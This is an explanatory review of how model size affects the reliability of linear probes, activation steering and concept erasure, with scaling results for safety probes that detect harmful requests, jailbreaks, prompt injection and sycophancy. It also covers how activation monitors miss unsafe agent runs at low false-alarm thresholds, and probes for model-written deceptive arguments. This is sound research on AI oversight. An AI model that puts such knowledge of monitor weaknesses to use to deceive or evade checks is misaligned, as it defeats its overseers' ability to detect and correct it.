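# How Model Size Affects the Reliability of Activation Steering, Concept Erasure and Linear Probes

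## Reading and changing concepts inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To make each prediction, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers. Many human concepts, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, are represented in these numbers in a fairly simple way. A linear probe reads a concept from these numbers, a steering vector changes them to push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and concept erasure removes the concept from them. None of these tools alters the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. It is less clear how well the tools work as models get larger, which matters because a method that works on a model with a few billion parameters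 may have to work on a far bigger one.

### One token's path through the network

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, follows the word "cat" through a transformer, the standard design for language models. A tokenizer first turns the word into an ID number, 1777 in the example. The model looks up the list of numbers, called a vector, for that ID and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and a second part, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, "sleeps" might be more likely than "jumps".

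Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, called the residual stream, as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information added by one layer stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. A researcher can therefore add a vector to the stream partway through the model and expect it to affect the remaining layers.

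An activation, written h, is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. The number of entries in h is the model's width, d, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The number of layers is the model's depth. GPT-3 has 96 layers, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 28 layers and a width of 3,584. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a probe on one layer of this Qwen2.5 model therefore has 3,584 weights, one per entry, and a probe on all layers has 100,352. Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, which makes positions comparable between models of different depths. Layer 14 of the Qwen2.5 model, for example, has a relative depth of 0.5.

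In theory, no single entry of h has a special meaning, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, and get the same output. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that some entries do stand out in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to the training algorithm. The theory is still a good reason to look for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries.

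### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that models store many concepts as directions in activation space, and that the further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out that people use the term in at least three senses. The first is that word pairs that differ in one concept ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") differ by parallel vectors. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues proved that the three are connected, but only for the final layer. Even there, the vector that measures a concept and the vector that changes it are the same only after a suitable change of coordinates.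 Most probing and steering is done in middle layers, where no such theorem applies.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a model the hypothesis covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has good counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature isn't one of the features it covers.

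Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers state each claim for a single model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can change a probe's accuracy. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99%. A result for one model also may not hold for another with different training data or a different architecture, and larger models often differ in both.

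A probe may also succeed because the information is present in h, even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether the model uses it, one has to change h and see how the output changes.

### Three operations on one vector

A linear probe computes a score:

s = w·h + b

The term w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its own weight in w. The constant b shifts the total. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, often by logistic regression, which chooses the values that make the correct labels most probable. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection.

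Steering replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took v from a single pair of prompts, one expressing love, say, and the other hate. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over N pairs of positive and negative examples, x⁺ and x⁻:

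v = (1/N) Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using multiple-choice questions. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. The researchers then added v at every token position after the user's prompt. In the chat versions of Llama 2, a model family from Meta, the effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

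*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) also tests a version that divides v by its own length, so that α alone sets the size of the push. This matters for comparisons across model sizes because, without the division, the same α gives a larger push in whichever model has the longer v.

Erasure by projection replaces h with

h − (u·h)u

where u is a vector of length 1 that points along the concept. The number u·h is how far h extends in that direction, and subtracting that much of u leaves nothing along it. One projection may not be enough, since other directions can carry the same label. Some methods therefore fit a probe, project out its direction and repeat on what remains, while LEACE computes a single edit meant to defeat every linear probe at once.

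A model of width two shows all three at work. Suppose the concept is positive sentiment. Two positive reviews give the activations (3, 6) and (5, 3), and their negative counterparts give (1, 1) and (1, 0). The differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3), so the CAA vector is their mean, v = (3, 4). It has length 5, which makes u = (0.6, 0.8). Along u the positive reviews lie at 6.6 and 5.4, the negative ones at 1.4 and 0.6. A probe with w = u and b = −3.5 puts its zero point halfway between the two group averages and gets all four right. Now take a new token with h = (2, 1):

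| | Activation | Distance along u | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Erased | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −3.5 |

Steering moved the token from the negative side to the positive side. Erasure removes the differences between inputs that the probe measures, so the probe scores this token at −3.5, the same as every other erased activation, and classifies them all as negative rather than neutral.

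Steering and erasure can also change other concepts, depending on how the model represents them. If it represents formality along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to u, the value of formality stays at 1 in every row of the table. If it represents formality in the first entry instead, steering raises the value from 2 to 3.5 and erasure lowers it to 0.8. Some of this interference is hard to avoid in real models, which seem to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

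After erasure in the toy model, the two positive reviews lie at −1.2 and 2.2 along the remaining direction, and the two negative ones lie at 0.2 and 0.8. No single cut-off separates the positive reviews from the negative ones, but the rule "close to 0.5 means negative" classifies all four correctly. A nonlinear probe or a later layer of the network can therefore still detect a concept that no linear probe can.

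### What "reliable" can mean

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) define the reliability of an intervention precisely in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They train separate probes to check the edited activation. Completeness, C, is how thoroughly the edit changed the target concept, and selectivity, S, is how little it changed the others. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. In tests on BERT, an older language model from Google, no method did well at every layer, and methods that remove a concept were far less reliable than methods that switch it to another value. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure on models as different in size as Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

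Useful as it is, this score describes the edited activation and not what the model goes on to write. Studies of probes and steering also use "reliable" for several other properties, and a larger model could gain on one while losing on another:

- Accuracy on new examples. A probe should sort inputs that played no part in fitting it, ideally from a different source.
- Average effect. Steering should move behaviour in the intended direction over a whole test set.
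- Consistency across inputs. A vector that raises the chance of the target answer by 12 points on every input has the same average as one that raises it by 20 points on four inputs in five and lowers it by 20 on the fifth. Braun notes that steering vectors with a positive average often do nothing, or the opposite of what one wants, on particular inputs.
- Freedom from side effects. Panickssery and colleagues checked their steered models on ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found little change, though large multipliers did make the models' free text worse.
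- Survival when the model changes. This may mean that the same recipe, run again on the new model, yields a direction that works. It may also mean, much more demandingly, that the old direction itself still works.

### Ranking and false alarms

For probes the usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold slides from high to low. The area has a simpler reading. It is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, with ties counting half, and Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

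AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the two scores. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In the toy model the sentiment probe starts at 1, since each positive review outscores each negative one. After erasure every pair is a tie and the value is 0.5. Probe error, the quantity that Wu and Wei track, is 1 minus AUROC.

AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold. Adding 2 to every input's score leaves AUROC unchanged but may greatly increase the number of alarms at a fixed threshold. AUROC also averages over the whole ROC curve, including parts where no operator would run a monitor. If eight of 100 harmless inputs score above all 100 harmful inputs and the other 92 score below them, AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows at most five false alarms would catch no harmful inputs, because they all score below the top eight harmless ones.

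Much the same thing happened in one of Gao's experiments, which exposed an AI agent to hostile instructions hidden in the output of its tools. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual runs, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run.

A probe's threshold can also give more false alarms on new data than intended. In the same experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7 to 20% on test data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When thresholds were set for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions, the false-alarm rate on prompts from real users was 12 to 20% in one collection and 15 to 26% in another, depending on the model. So if AUROC improves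 with model size, the probe ranks examples better, but the false-alarm rate at a given threshold still has to be measured on the kind of input the monitor will receive.

### What changes when a model is larger

Increasing a model's parameter count always changes something else about it, usually the width of the residual stream and the number of layers. Extra width gives a probe more weights to fit, and extra layers leave more computation between an intervention and the output. A steering vector with 3,584 entries can't be added to a residual stream of a different width unless it is first mapped to that width.

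Models of different sizes may also differ in their training. A developer may train the larger model on more text or a different mixture of text, fine-tune it differently, or train the smaller model to imitate a larger one. Any of these differences could explain why a probe or steering vector works differently on two released models of different sizes.

Wu and Wei's results give some idea of how much the recipe matters. On a test of true and false statements, probe error fell steadily with size within each of five model families, but each doubling in size cut the error by 24% in the steepest family and only 7% in the flattest. Over a fourfold increase in size, the error falls by about 42% in one family and 14% in the other, a difference that parameter count alone cannot explain.

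Deshpande and colleagues call the existing evidence on how model size affects steering contradictory. Their own comparison uses two models, OLMo-2 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. This can show which of the two responds better to steering, but attributing the difference to size requires a series of models built and trained the same way. The Pythia models come close, since their developers trained them on the same text in the same order, although their width and depth mostly increase together.

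## Overlap between features in narrow and wide models

Width has the clearest theory behind it of anything that changes as a model grows. A wider residual stream has room for more directions that barely overlap, so reading or changing one feature should disturb the others less. The argument starts from very small networks.

### Why a network lets features overlap

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of feature values into a shorter vector h and then recover the list from h. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network gave each feature a direction, and h was the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover a feature, the network took the dot product of h with that feature's direction, added a constant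 and replaced any negative result with zero. Without this last step, known as ReLU, the networks never stored more features than h had dimensions.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number of features it represents depends on their sparsity, or how often they are zero. When the features are rarely zero, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it fits four features into the two dimensions as opposite pairs and drops only the least important. At 90%, it keeps all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

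Two features represented in opposite directions show why sparsity matters. When only one is active, the reading for the other is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so there is no error. When both are active, they cancel, and the network loses information about them. If each is independently active on 10% of inputs, both are active on only 1%, whereas dropping one feature would cause an error on 10%. If each is active on 90% of inputs, both are active on 81%, which makes sharing a dimension a poor choice.

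The number of dimensions limits how many features a network can represent. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned in networks where equally important features far outnumbered the dimensions.

### How much noise the overlap adds

A linear probe has no ReLU, so its score includes interference from every active feature. Suppose that an activation is a sum of features,

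h = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + f₃u₃ + …

where each u is a feature's direction, with length 1, and each f is its strength. Reading the first feature along its own direction gives

u₁·h = f₁ + f₂(u₁·u₂) + f₃(u₁·u₃) + …

The probe should measure f₁, and the rest is interference. Each product u₁·u₂ is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 0 when they are at right angles.

For random directions the typical cosine is easy to work out. Rotate the space so that u₁ points along the first axis. The cosine is now just the first entry of u₂. The squares of the d entries of u₂ add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square is 1/d on average. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d, and is as often negative as positive. With k other active features of strength 1, the expected squares add up to k/d, so the noise is typically about √(k/d), compared with a signal of 1. For k = 100:

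| Model | Width d | Typical cosine, 1/√d | Noise, √(100/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 896 | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3,584 | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.11 |

Published configurations match the larger widths. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, lists 28 attention heads of 128 entries each for the 7-billion-parameter model, which gives a width of 3,584. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 64 heads for the 72-billion-parameter model, which at 128 entries per head gives a width of 8,192.

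Quadrupling the width halves the noise, which can greatly reduce a probe's errors. If the noise follows a bell curve, a probe at width 896 ranks a random negative example above a random positive one in about 1.7% of pairs. At width 3,584, this happens in fewer than one in 80,000 pairs. The real probes in Wu and Wei's study improved far more slowly with size, so random interference is probably not their main source of error.

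A fitted probe doesn't have to read along u₁ either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), points out that the interference depends on the overlap between the probe's direction and the other features' directions. Training can therefore tilt the probe away from the features that most often interfere with it, and √(k/d) is an estimate for a probe without this correction.

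### The same overlap in steering

When a steering vector v has length 1, adding it at strength α changes the reading of any other feature, with direction u, by

α(u·v)

which is typically about α/√d. For α = 10, a push ten times as strong as an ordinary active feature, the shift is 0.33, 0.17 or 0.11 at the three widths. These are the numbers in the table again, because √100 = 10. There is one difference. Interference in a probe varies with the features that happen to be active, while a fixed steering vector shifts a given feature by the same amount on every token.

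If α stays the same, the shift shrinks with width. But under these assumptions an activation with k active features has a length of about √k, so setting α to a fixed fraction c of that length causes a typical shift of c√(k/d). In that case, the shift again shrinks with width only if k grows more slowly than d.

A wider model also has more features to disturb. The squared shifts across n features add up to about α²n/d. If n doubles when the width d doubles, the total stays the same but is spread over more features, each shifted less. This helps if later layers filter out small shifts, as the toy networks do with a negative bias before the ReLU. Otherwise, the benefit is less clear.

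### Trained directions are not random

Training arranges features, so one might expect the random estimate to be far too pessimistic. On average it can't be. A result known as the Welch bound puts the mean squared cosine among n directions in d dimensions at no less than

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

When n is much larger than d, the minimum average overlap is close to 1/d. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) counted features in Pythia-410M, a model of width 1,024, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations into many directions, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. It found about 28,700 latents in use at layer 12, or 28 per dimension. For those numbers, the minimum is 96% of 1/d. Training can do little to reduce the average overlap, but it can determine which features overlap. In the toy networks, features that never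 occur together tend to point in opposite directions, where the overlap does little harm.

Correlated features are more of a problem for the estimate. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together are placed at right angles if the model has enough dimensions, close together if it has fewer, and merged into a single direction if it has very few. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used data closer to real language, training a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Related words ended up with overlapping directions. The overlap was useful because "December" in a passage raised the reading for "Christmas", which often did appear in the same passage. The directions for the months formed a circle, as they do in language models.

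The overlap between Christmas and December helps a probe for Christmas when the two words occur together, but causes false alarms on passages about an ordinary week in December. Steering towards Christmas also pushes the model towards December. Neither effect has to shrink as 1/√d, because the overlap reflects a real correlation rather than a shortage of dimensions. Width does have some influence, since the clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800. But the clusters came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language-model training.

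### Whether more features are active in a wider model

The most serious objection is that the number of active features, k, may grow in proportion to width, which would leave √(k/d) unchanged. For example, an increase from 100 active features at width 896 to 914 at width 8,192 would cancel the whole gain.

The number of represented features active in an input, k, probably increases with width. If doubling the width doubles the number of features, and the new ones are active as often as the old, k doubles too. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, worked out when this growth stops in toy networks with up to 10,000 features. Below a critical width, the network leaves some features out, and extra width goes mainly to fitting more of them in. Above it, every feature has a direction, and extra width reduces the overlap. The critical width grows roughly as k·ln(n/k),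 where n is the total number of features and k now counts all the features active in an input, including any that the network leaves out. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active at a time, this gives 265 times a constant that the formula doesn't specify.

Sarkar and Deka use a similar formula to estimate that the critical width of Pythia-410M is 1,065 at layer 12 and 1,186 at layer 16, slightly more than its actual width. If that is right, extra width may add features in smaller Pythia models and reduce the overlap between features in larger ones.

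Real features also differ in how often they occur. Guo and colleagues found that their networks represented the rarest features last, so the features that a wider model adds should be active less often than those it already had. If frequencies fall off as one over rank, as word frequencies roughly do, going from 30,000 features to 300,000 raises k by only about a fifth, and most of the benefit of width remains.

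Few measurements of k exist. Sarkar and Deka found averages of 218 active latents at layer 12 and 249 at layer 16, which would put the noise at 0.46 and 0.49, higher than in any row of the table. But the count depends on the SAE as well as the model. In a toy example with 50 features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives the correct number of active latents as 11 for the full set, but 7.6 for an SAE with only 25 latents. Sarkar and Deka's averages also come from a single model, so they can't show whether k rises with width.

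### Overlap measured in language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore measured how overlap changes with width in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They used the output matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. It has one row per token, and each row has d entries, where d is the model's width. They scaled every row to length 1 and computed the cosine between each pair. The mean squared cosine fell roughly as 1/d, though they call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line.

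This agrees with the estimate, but it is weaker support than it looks, because random rows would also give 1/d and the Welch bound rules out anything much lower. The measurement does show that tokens in wide models don't cluster enough to cancel the benefit of width. However, it covers only tokens at the very end of the network, whereas most probes and steering vectors deal with broader concepts in the middle layers.

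Liu and colleagues also measured loss, the error in predicting the next token. The part that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the power of −1 that their toy model predicts if overlap causes the error. But wider models usually have more layers too, so width may not explain the whole drop. In the toy model, the rarest features could also end up squeezed together, with overlaps that hardly fell as width increased. A probe for a rare concept may therefore gain less from width than the average overlap suggests.

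Work from 2026 supports the result on loss more than the one on overlap. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026), who also co-wrote the original paper, fitted the losses of the Pythia models and DeepMind's Chinchilla models with separate terms for width and depth. A 1/d term for width fitted well, although they acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range to be conclusive. Shi and colleagues, more cautiously, think the measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix but don't identify what drives loss in the rest of the network. None of these papers reports how the overlap between concepts in the middle layers changes with width.

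One experiment suggests that width may matter little for broad concepts. Sarkar and Deka trained narrower models to imitate Pythia-410M, then fitted linear probes for six properties of a text, such as whether it was in French or about sports. At width 128, an eighth of the original, accuracy changed by an average of only 1.3 percentage points, even though the noise should have been almost three times as large with the same k. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.9% for French and from 96.5% to 94.1% for sports, but rose from 84.0% to 86.9% for computer code. Sarkar and Deka suggest that hundreds of latents support each property, so enough of them survive. They also averaged the activations over the whole text before probing, which would cancel much of the noise from individual tokens.

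### Predictions for probes and steering

If k grows more slowly than width, linear probes should make fewer errors in wider models, and steering should have smaller side effects on unrelated concepts. The gain should be modest. In the models that Liu and colleagues examined, the parameter count grew roughly as width to the power 2.5, so ten times the parameters means about 2.5 times the width and 37% less noise. They also note that beyond about 70 billion parameters, developers have mostly added depth, which does not reduce overlap. Probes for fine distinctions on single tokens should improve more than probes for the topic of a whole text. Steering's side effects on closely related concepts may not shrink.

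This analysis covers one activation at one layer. Later layers can amplify a steering vector's effect, filter it out or undo it, and the geometry of overlapping directions doesn't predict which will happen.

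## How probe error falls as models grow

If wider models have more room between features, probes should make fewer errors on them. Wu and Wei measured this effect by training probes on 20 base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. The models come from five families and have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from between 32 and a million labelled examples. Probe error, measured as 1 minus AUROC, followed two fairly simple formulas, one based on model size and the other on both model size and the number of labelled examples.

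### Examples that differ in a few words

A trend in probe error shows up only if the task is hard enough that probes on small models make mistakes. Most public safety datasets are too easy. Wu and Wei tried 26 of them. On 14, they could also test a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and two-word phrases in a text, and it reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. On seven of those 14, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B needed just 32 labels to reach 0.90. If the harmful examples mention bombs and the harmless ones mention cakes, almost any model's activations will separate them, so a larger model can hardly do better.

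Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For true and false statements, they took facts from a public database, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and made each one false by swapping in an answer that is true of someone else, such as the Marine Corps. The answer alone therefore doesn't reveal whether the statement is true. For harmful requests, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote requests from public collections and wrote a harmless version of each. A question about printing passable twenty-pound notes, for example, became a question about printing stage money.

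In the jailbreak data, both requests of a pair appear inside the same jailbreak prompt. In the prompt-injection data, both appear inside the same email, web page or other data that an AI agent might read. In the policy dataset, the same content appears once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't. In the sycophancy dataset, a user makes a true or false claim and the assistant agrees.

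The wording of the pairs still contains some clues to the label. Of some 520,000 pairs, about 7,400 more had the word "never" only in the harmful half than had it only in the harmless half, even after a round of corrections to the harmful requests. In the sycophancy dataset, the assistant gives the same reply in both halves, so a probe only has to detect that the user's claim is false, which is a narrower task than detecting sycophancy. No model in the study reads its own writing, which makes results comparable across sizes but leaves out cases where the model itself flatters or deceives.

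### Error with a million labels

Wu and Wei used two kinds of linear probe. The last-token probe reads one layer at the end of the prompt. The all-layer probe reads every layer at every token, and a text's score is the highest of its smoothed token scores. On true and false statements, with a million labels, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. If both axes are logarithmic, the seven sizes lie close to a straight line, which means that the error follows a power law:

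E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is 0.15, the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α is 0.22. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. All seven models are within 0.012 of the line.

Because probe error falls by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase in model size, each increase improves AUROC by less than the one before. By this formula, AUROC rises by about 0.06 between 1 and 10 billion parameters and by just under 0.04 between 10 and 100 billion. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) found a similar rate in probes that detect when a model internally represents its output as wrong. Across 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters, AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size.

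Wu and Wei's probe error fell with size on all six tasks in all five families, for both kinds of probe. The rate varied a good deal. For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5:

| Task | Change in error per doubling | Labels for an error of 0.10, 7B | Labels for an error of 0.10, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | ×0.75 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | ×0.75 | 3,000 | 780 |
| True and false statements | ×0.86 | not reached | 2,900 |
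| Jailbreaks | ×0.87 | not reached | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | ×0.88 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | ×0.89 | 220,000 | 88,000 |

The power law fits policy violation least well, with an average deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other tasks. Wu and Wei suspect that the cause is the labels, which come from a mixture of human votes, category lists and other language models. In the Gemma-4 family, each doubling of model size cuts the error on this task by only about 3%. Wrong labels limit the AUROC that any probe can reach, so they may explain this flat trend better than the models do.

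The rate at which error falls also differs between model families. On true and false statements, each doubling of model size cuts probe error by 24% in Qwen3.5, 21% in Gemma-4, 14% in Qwen2.5, 11% in OLMo-3 and 7% in Ministral-3. Some of these figures are based on very few models. The largest Qwen2.5 model is 147 times the size of the smallest, but the three Ministral-3 models span a factor of only 3.6, and OLMo-3 has just two sizes, so a line always fits its results perfectly.

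Wu and Wei tested how much a narrow range of model sizes affects the fit by refitting the law to neighbouring Qwen2.5 models. With two models at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and in one pair the larger model had the higher error. The estimates became stable once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. The steep slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are probably real, because they are steeper than any Qwen2.5 slope over a similar range. Ministral-3's flat slope for the all-layer probe could be due to chance, but its slope for the last-token probe is flatter than in any comparable run.

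### Larger models need fewer labels

Few projects have a million labels for each new kind of harm. With D labels, the error follows

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where B is 3,400 for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 and true and false statements. With no labels, the fraction B/(B + D√N) is 1 and the error is 0.5, which is chance. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches E(N). The probe is halfway there when D = B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway.

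Suppose a team has 1,000 labels. For a model with 7 billion parameters, √N is 2.65 and the fraction is 3,400/(3,400 + 2,650), or 0.56. For 70 billion parameters, √N is 8.37 and the fraction is 0.29.

| | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Error with unlimited labels, E(N) | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Distance from there to chance, 0.5 − E(N) | 0.402 | 0.441 |
| Fraction of that distance left after 1,000 labels | 0.56 | 0.29 |
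| Error with 1,000 labels | 0.32 | 0.19 |

With 1,000 labels, the larger model's probe error is 0.14 lower than the smaller model's, but with unlimited labels it is only 0.04 lower. The advantage at 1,000 labels therefore comes mostly from the probe learning faster on the larger model. The smaller model would need about 4,500 labels to reach the same error of 0.19, and no number of labels would bring its error down to 0.06.

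The label formula typically misses the Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst. Around the sizes in the example, it understates how many fewer labels the larger model needs. It predicts that reaching an error of 0.20 takes about 3,500 labels on the 7-billion-parameter model and 850 on the 72-billion one, but the real probes needed 6,200 and 480. Larger models also don't always need fewer labels, since the probe on the 3-billion-parameter model needed only 3,100. Wu and Wei fitted the exponent of N separately in each family and got values from 0.11 in Ministral-3 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5, so the square root in the formula is uncertain too.

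Even so, the overall trend is surprising, because a classifier with more weights usually needs more data to fit them. The all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest, yet its halfway point fell from about 8,200 labels to 240. The direction that separates true from false must be much easier to find in the largest model.

Reduced interference is one possible reason, and the last-token probes weakly support it. The Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters have the same width, 5,120, and their probes needed 65 and 63 labels to get halfway. The 72-billion-parameter model is wider, and its probe needed 15. The all-layer probes fit this explanation less well, because the halfway point rose from about 850 labels to 1,360 between the two models of equal width.

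The all-layer probe also loses its advantage as models grow. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 above the last-token probe's on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but less than 0.005 above it on the two largest. In a large model, one token at one layer holds nearly all the linear information about truth that the all-layer probe can find. Small nonlinear networks did no better than linear probes on the 13 models Wu and Wei tested, which gives no sign that models store truth in a form a linear probe can't read, though some still might.

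### Predicting the next model

A developer could use the formulas to plan a probe for a model that doesn't exist yet. Wu and Wei tested this by fitting the formulas to three or more of the smallest models in a family and predicting the probe error for the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. When they instead extended a straight line through the two largest fitted models, only 54% were within 0.02. Across the whole learning curve, from 32 labels upwards, only 47% of the formulas' predictions were within 0.02.

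Neighbouring models often have similar errors, so simply assuming that the next model will have the same error as the largest fitted model can work fairly well. This assumption came within 25% of the measured error 49% of the time, compared with 72% for the power law. The power law's advantage is clearer when predicting the errors of much larger models. When fitted to three Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, it predicted the errors of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the assumption of no change.

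The right value of N is unclear for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. The trend for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives a last-token error of 0.028 if N is the total and 0.089 if N is the number used per token. The measured error was 0.044, which is closer to the figure for the total on a logarithmic scale.

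### Knowledge, training and size

A probe can't detect a false statement about Bruce Darnell's military service unless the model has some information about him. Larger models store more facts, so probe error in classifying statements as true or false would fall with size even if their representations became no cleaner.

The sycophancy dataset offers a partial check, because it keeps only the facts that a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters judged correctly. Error fell faster there, by 25% per doubling instead of 14%. However, the filter was weak. About 12% of the pairs passed it, while random answers would have passed 25%, so many of the small model's correct judgments may have been lucky guesses. Harmful requests are better evidence, because recognizing them takes little knowledge of obscure people, and error on them also fell by 25% per doubling. But the task still requires some understanding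 of the world, such as knowing that printing stage money is harmless.

Longer training can reduce error as much as a large increase in size. Wu and Wei fitted last-token probes to versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model saved at different points in training, all with the same width and parameter count. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage, and to 0.111 in the released model. Based on the trend across model sizes in the OLMo-3 family, a reduction this large would take a model more than 20 times as big. Under the size law, the whole difference in error between two released models counts as an effect of size, even if they also differ in amount of training.

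Depth seems to matter less than width or parameter count. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 include three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes. Across the six tasks, the larger models' error was about 30% lower on average, as the size law predicted. Across model families, width and parameter count predicted error about equally well, and both did better than the number of layers. Width and parameter count mostly increase together, so these comparisons can't show that width is the cause.

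### Do larger models expose deception or write it differently?

A deception monitor has to work on text the model itself writes, so Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had each model produce its own examples. They reduced multiple-choice questions from MMLU to one right and one wrong option, then asked the model for a short, persuasive argument for one of them. Arguments for the wrong option counted as deceptive. After another model checked whether the arguments followed the instructions, the researchers fitted a logistic-regression probe to the activations at the last token.

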